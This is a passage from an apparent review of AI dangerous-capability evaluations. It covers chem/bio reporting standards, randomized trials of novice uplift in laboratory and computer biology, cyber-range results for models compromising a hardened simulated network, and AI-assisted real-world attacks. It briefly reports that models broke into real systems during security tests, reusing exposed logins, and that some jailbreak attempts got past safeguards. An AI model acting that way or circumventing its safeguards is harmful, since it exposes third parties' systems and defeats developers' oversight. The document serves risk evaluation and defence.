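Outsiders can judge a test only if developers report its results in enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a specific threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and nothing otherwise.

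Under one criterion, developers should state what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose that score before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test about laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, so an easy test like this can rule that capability out. A higher score can't rule it in, because choosing from a list is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

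Developers' reports from spring 2025 fell well short of the standard, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, and 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra does give the number of questions, a human comparison and a threshold for each of its four tests of whether the model can help beginners.

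STREAM covers only how well a test is reported. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer could meet the standard with a badly flawed test, as long as readers can see the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Even a good test with a full report is not enough to estimate risk, and Turner's review is mainly about what is missing. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, draws on hundreds of papers about benchmarks, human trials, the screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. In the SHP2 test, for example, Astra's predictions scored 0.40, better than its predecessor's 0.30. To turn that into a change in risk, someone would have to know how many laboratory experiments the better predictions would save, whether they would be as good for dangerous proteins,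 and whether the number of experiments was what had limited attackers.

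## Whether models help novices do biology

A model that outscores virologists on written questions adds to the danger only if people can use its answers. In the largest laboratory trial to test this, people with models were no more likely to finish the work than people with only the internet. In a study published the same month, beginners with models did far better than those without on biology problems done at a computer. Both studies used models from 2025.

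### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial of 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

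Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The three core tasks were cell culture, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

The staff told participants what to produce, but participants had to find a method, work out which machines they needed and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

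In some ways, the participants' work was easier than a real attempt to make a dangerous virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site notes that the virus participants made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. In other ways the work was harder, because participants could study only during their sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

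### How many people succeeded

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed this, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
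| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant. But the people who kept attending may have differed between the two groups in ways that randomisation would otherwise have evened out. This was also one of several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by chance alone.

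Hong and colleagues then split the four harder tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the last step of joining the DNA.

Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than a coin landing heads 21 times out of 22, because the steps aren't independent. Nobody can complete the fourth step of a task without completing the third, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. An analysis that allowed for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Models probably helped beginners get started and make progress, but it is much less clear that they helped them finish.

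The participants seem to have had a similar impression. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What the trial could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, so models may still have had an effect. Chance has a large influence when only nine of 153 people succeed. If two more people with models had completed the core tasks, the model group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%.

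When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. (Outside forecasters also expected a larger effect than the trial found.) The work proved much harder than that, and low success rates make a difference harder to detect. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

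Here *p*₁ is the success rate without models and *p*₂ is the rate with them. The 1.645 comes from testing only for an improvement at the 5% significance level, as Hong and colleagues did, and the 0.842 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If *p*₁ is 6.6% and *p*₂ is 20%, *n* is about 76, the size of each group in the trial.

The trial could therefore have reliably detected a tripling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 20%, but not a much smaller rise. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group.

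People with models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If models had doubled the number of beginners who could do this kind of work, that would matter to anyone worried about epidemics, but this trial would probably not have detected it.

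### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together. Their statistical model assumes that each person's skill affects all of their work, and that having a language model affects the tasks in related but not identical ways. The strong result in cell culture therefore raises the estimate for virus production a little, and the weak result for joining DNA lowers the estimates for the other tasks.

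In this analysis, language models multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) If 20% of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, this effect would mean that 28% could complete it using models, with an interval from 15% to 52%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

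Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results, and it generalises from only five tasks, so it can't show for certain whether models helped. It gives an 86% probability that they helped at least somewhat on a typical task. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it suggests that mid-2025 models didn't triple the average beginner's chance of success at such tasks.

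Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, while the model group had about 1.8 times the odds of the internet group. A bright beginner without a model may therefore do about as well as an average one with a model. The average student in Boston, with or without a model, would not represent an unusually able or determined attacker well.

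### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results that contrast with the trial's modest ones. The researchers, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could choose from several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, much as in the laboratory trial.

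In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them. That is roughly three and a half times as high, a very large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without and 22% for expert virologists. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, those without scored 10%, and experts scored 31%. On the molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons may make the novices look better relative to experts than they are.

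Models failed to help on only one test, a long virology problem on which people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because everyone had been given the key scientific paper. If so, much of the benefit of using a model comes from its ability to find the right information, and it helps less when people already have it. But the result is hard to interpret, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models refused some requests.

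### People who did worse than their models

On many of the tests, models alone scored higher than novices using models. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. Some novices must have failed to get the right answer from a model, or got it and rejected it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The difference may not show much about how well novices and models work together, because a few participants found that the questions were available online.

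If novices were limiting what the models could do, models could help more with this kind of work without improving, because people would learn to rely on them. But deferring to a model helps only when the model is right more often than the person, and participants judged that poorly. When people with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. People without models were even more overconfident.

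Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since participants who never mentioned a safeguard may not have run into one. The researchers asked them to answer test questions, not to plan an attack.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller study falls between these two. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They were given a common three-day exercise in which bacteria receive a new gene and produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with the o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

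Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the exercise on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without.

These numbers are too small to show much. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, the group using it would have at least as large a lead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small for statistically significant results.

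The researchers' observations of how people used the models are more useful. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and found it distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. They argue that future studies should record where a model helps and where it misleads people, because a count of successes doesn't show why people fail.

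### Why the two main results differ

The laboratory trial and the computer study both involved beginners and used similar models. In the computer study, novices with models had about four times the odds of a right answer compared with novices without them. In the laboratory, they had 1.8 times the odds of success at cell culture but only 0.8 times the odds at joining DNA. AISI found 4.7 times the odds of success for written laboratory plans, close to the computer study's result, as you would expect for a writing task.

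The difference between the tasks is part of the explanation. In the computer study, a participant could pass an expert's question to a model, and the model's answer was all the task required. In the laboratory, beginners had to work out what to ask and then carry out the advice by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer.

Feedback was also slower in the lab. Someone at a computer could compare several models' answers within minutes, while someone growing cells had to wait days to learn whether the advice had worked. Handling liquids was the exception, because participants could repeat it quickly. People without models typically needed eight attempts to succeed, and people with models needed five. Most people never succeeded at joining DNA, and those who did typically needed two attempts.

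The studies also measured success differently. A test gives credit for each right answer, so a rise from 5% to 28% is a big improvement even though the person still gets most questions wrong. In a laboratory project, uncorrected mistakes add up, so someone who was right 28% of the time would get three answers right in a row only about 2% of the time.

When Hong and colleagues measured partial progress by counting the steps people completed, models seemed to help in the laboratory as well. So the two studies don't really contradict each other. Models from 2025 helped beginners a lot with answering questions and somewhat with starting laboratory work, but nobody has shown that they helped beginners complete a long project.

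### The tacit-knowledge explanation

Many biologists would say that tacit knowledge explains the laboratory result. A written method may tell you to mix something gently, but you learn how gently by trying it and making mistakes. On this view, a model can give a beginner everything in the literature and still leave out what matters most. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly write that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also treats limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

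The term covers several different things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from SecureBio, separate three kinds that other researchers have described:

- **Weak** tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like a steady hand.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge is spread across a team whose members each know part of the work.

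A language model might supply much of the knowledge that can be put into words, judging by models' scores on troubleshooting questions. It can describe a hand movement, but a beginner still has to practise it.

However, this explanation fits the trial imperfectly. More than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, which surprised Hong and colleagues. Cell culture was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. People did much worse at joining DNA, although it begins with a problem they can solve entirely on a computer. If missing hand skills were the main obstacle, we would expect cell culture to be the harder task.

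### What went wrong when people joined DNA

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, investigated this in November 2026 by comparing participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the beginning of the DNA task, when participants had to choose the right components from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. A model with enough information should have been able to make these choices without any laboratory work.

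In the original data, this step looked easy, because 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had apparently chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong components, and that another four had used the right components with the wrong method. Only 29 people had ended up with an approach that could have worked. This is what happened to the whole model group:

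| Outcome of the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right components and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who didn't complete the task, only 17 had clearly used a workable approach and failed in the laboratory. The success rate among people with a workable approach was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Under the original coding, it would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

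The incorrect advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the conversations may explain many of these wrong choices. Hong and colleagues had also noticed signs of bad advice. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without, but they didn't get the right materials any more often. Quick, confident but wrong advice would produce this pattern, and it would also explain why the model group was ahead at every stage of the task except the last.

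If correct advice had led all 60 people to use the right approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory.

The reanalysis's new counts also cover only the model group and one step of one task, so they don't show whether people without models chose better or worse methods. And 17 of the 29 people who chose a workable method still failed, so hands-on skill, or something else after that choice, remained a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that missing tacit knowledge was not the only problem, but they don't show that it was unimportant.

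### Whether basic laboratory skill is a strong barrier

Jia and colleagues go further and argue that society relies too much on the clumsiness of beginners. They place laboratory skills on a range from routine to expert, according to how long it takes to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
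| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the expert skills at the bottom of the table are a real obstacle, but argue that basic skills are not, because so many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Good instructions are easy to find, and many procedures work despite some mistakes.

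Most of these people had teachers, though, and the students in the competition work in teams. The laboratory trial is a better test of what someone can learn alone, and it partly supports the argument. Half of the people without models had mastered handling tiny volumes within about three days, and half had succeeded at cell culture by day 45. With models, these times fell to about two days and 31 days. Five people completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet.

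Still, most participants never produced the virus, even with a laboratory and supplies provided for them. The argument also depends on the claim that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody could responsibly publish the details. If the claim is wrong, the need for skills that take years to learn would still protect us.

If Jia and colleagues are right, the danger from beginners is greater than many people think, but language models are not necessarily responsible. If anyone can learn cell culture from videos in six weeks, a model that shortens this to four weeks adds only a little to the danger. A model would matter more if it could supply the judgement that otherwise takes years to develop, because a person with only basic skills could then do much more.

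### Newer models and the missing trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The 2025 models also depended much more on well-written prompts, which beginners often don't write. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

That seems plausible, but no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Evidence that a newer model gives the right advice doesn't show that a beginner would ask for it, believe it and carry it out. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. Until someone does, the best measurements of what beginners can do in a laboratory come from studies of models more than a year out of date.

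Newer tests of laboratory work, such as the simulated laboratory that Turner describes and OpenAI's 100 tasks on everyday data, don't involve beginners. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which doesn't involve them either, suggests that models still have an important weakness in choosing experiments. It uses 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Given the evidence available at the time, AI agents had to say what the laboratory should do next. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. A laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one, so a low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement.

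When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could often give such a hint without thinking about it, but a beginner usually couldn't.

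## Cyberattack and long autonomous tasks

Tests of hacking are much closer to real misuse than tests of biology. A hacking agent can run commands, read the output and try again by itself, while someone who gets good advice from a model about growing a virus still has to do the laboratory work. In April 2026, a model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, two models had taken over a far better protected network in every run they completed.

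### Why hacking tests are closer to real use

A simulated network can run the same operating systems and security software as a real company, so an attack that works in the test has a fair chance of working on a real network. Most biology tests, by contrast, replace the laboratory with written questions. An agent on a network also learns within seconds whether a command has worked.

Such quick feedback also makes extended reasoning worthwhile. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Hacking is much more like programming than virology is, so it should gain more from extended reasoning.

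Models have already used these skills on real systems by accident, and the break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Some real systems are evidently easier to enter than the simulated ones.

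### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI tests whole attacks by building "cyber ranges", simulated networks of several machines. The agent gets a goal and has to work out how to reach it. The Last Ones, the range that would take an expert about 20 hours, has 32 steps. Nobody defends the network, and the attacker starts with some access to it.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, also completed a second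 range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed. An assessment of one version of a model can therefore be out of date for a later version with the same name.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. Earlier ranges contained an attack route that the designers had planted. Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find one that the designers didn't know about, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

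The agents started with a connection to the network but no company login, and AISI told them only to gain administrator control of the research section. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and gives median times and costs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | | |
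| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

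Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that could only repeat published attacks would probably have failed.

In a long attack, as in a large Tower of Hanoi, a small difference in reliability at each step can decide the outcome, so the jump from no successes to a perfect record may not reflect a huge leap in skill. The security company Irregular found much smaller differences when it compared the two generations on shorter challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%.

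GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that its success rate on this network is high. If its true rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. But these runs don't show how well it would do on other networks, and AISI has published results for only one network of this difficulty.

### What the network test left out

AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a customer would get. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, so a criminal who needed help with a long attack would have to avoid that monitoring too.

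The network also had no active defenders. Its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI investigated alarms or removed the intruder. This may be the most important omission, because the ability to avoid detection has hardly improved. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A model that attacks much better but hides no better may do far worse against a company with a competent security team than in this test. Many smaller organisations have no such team, so the test is more realistic for them.

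A mistake in AISI's set-up also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Until AISI fixes the mistake and repeats the test, it will be hard to say how many runs would have failed to get past the outer machines.

Zorz lists several smaller limits. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old machines found on most companies' networks. These last two differences could make the simulation either easier or harder to attack than a real network. A model trained on tidy practice networks might struggle in a messy one, but old machines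 and careless users also give attackers more ways in.

Other choices probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though the two together might get further than either alone.

Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, judging that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but finding no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, but the two organisations tested different targets, and the term can describe anything from a well-run office network to a system that experts have tried for years to break. AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking.

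### How long a task models can finish

Cyber ranges are expensive to build, so there are only a few of them. To follow progress across many tasks, METR uses the time horizon. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has the form

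odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply its performance falls. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are even and the model succeeds half the time.

If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and *b* is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under 7 hours, and a 20% chance of completing one that takes 108 hours. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably finish three days' work. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may take much less or more time.

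METR (2026) found that the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons would grow about threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Because the tasks have changed, comparing those two figures gives only a rough measure of progress.

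METR had to add the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. METR (2026) reported in February that people had done most of its original tasks in eight hours or less, and even an expanded set was nearly saturated. Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. The estimates are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most.

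These tasks mainly involve software. AISI makes similar estimates for hacking, with a stricter success rate of 80%. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the new trend predicted. But AISI had timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a small token budget, so they give little more than a lower bound on its horizon.

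A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A serious cyberattack involves some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. An agent can check whether it has broken into a machine, but it can't so easily check whether the defenders have noticed, or whether shutting down a particular system would do much damage. Time horizons measured on checkable tasks may overstate how well models make those harder judgments.

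### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mythos Preview alarmed governments, though some security specialists thought the alarm excessive. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two abilities that people often confuse. An attacker must both find a flaw in software and exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software do something its owner didn't intend.

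Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Newer, harder tests showed a clear difference between the two models. Some people had thought they were equally good, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests.

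The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Twenty-one large organisations were using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The number of serious flaws recorded at these organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and companies that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even if their tools haven't improved.

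A better comparison would give an older model the same budget on the same software. The closest case in Epoch AI's review is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. The lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

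Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could still save a lot of work. If an expert needs an hour to check each reported flaw, finding a real one takes ten hours on average when one report in ten is real, but only an hour and a quarter when eight in ten are. A model that can exploit flaws can do some of this checking itself, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

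Specialists who used the new models in the spring also stressed how much the models depended on people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users' results might depend less on autonomous hacking than on how well people directed the models and checked their work. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in the field. The Zero Energy results have since weakened the point about human direction, at least on an undefended network. Evans' point depends on what attackers have actually done.

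### The PHP flaws and the attacks since September

A large natural test came in October 2026. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

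By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The Hacker News reported that, two days after the emergency release, PHP had warned of another unpatched flaw. PHP's maintainers said the critical flaws in a further update affected only unusual set-ups.

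Five days without mass attacks is only mildly reassuring, because the warnings and emergency measures may have prevented attacks, and a careful intruder can wait inside a system for months before doing anything visible. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, British officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, but expected that to change within months.

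Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had used agents in incidents at organisations in several sectors. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

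The clearest harm so far has come from ordinary attacks carried out at greater scale, and much less from the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. These attacks don't require the most capable models. Because they are ordinary, basic measures such as installing updates and removing old passwords still stop many of them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Models that help criminals break into software can also help its makers repair it. Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own code before releasing it, with full access and no need to hide, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

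A simple model shows why the effect might change over time. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws.

If attackers and defenders each find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers can use 9. If each side finds half, attackers can use 25, and if each finds 90%, attackers can again use only 9. Better AI could therefore make software less safe for a while and safer later, even if both sides always had equally good tools. In practice, the two sides often find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But the calculation also assumes that every fix reaches every user immediately, which is far from true.

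Slow updates matter especially because Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws that somebody had already found. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install the fix each week. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack, a quarter of the organisations that were vulnerable at the start are still exposed when it is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 91% are still exposed. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

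Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers much more than defenders, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A hospital that lets an agent change its systems has to worry that a faulty change will stop doctors from reading patients' records, while a criminal using an agent to attack the hospital doesn't. Chismon's argument is stronger for organisations that run software than for companies that write it, since a developer can test a fix on a copy before anyone relies on it.

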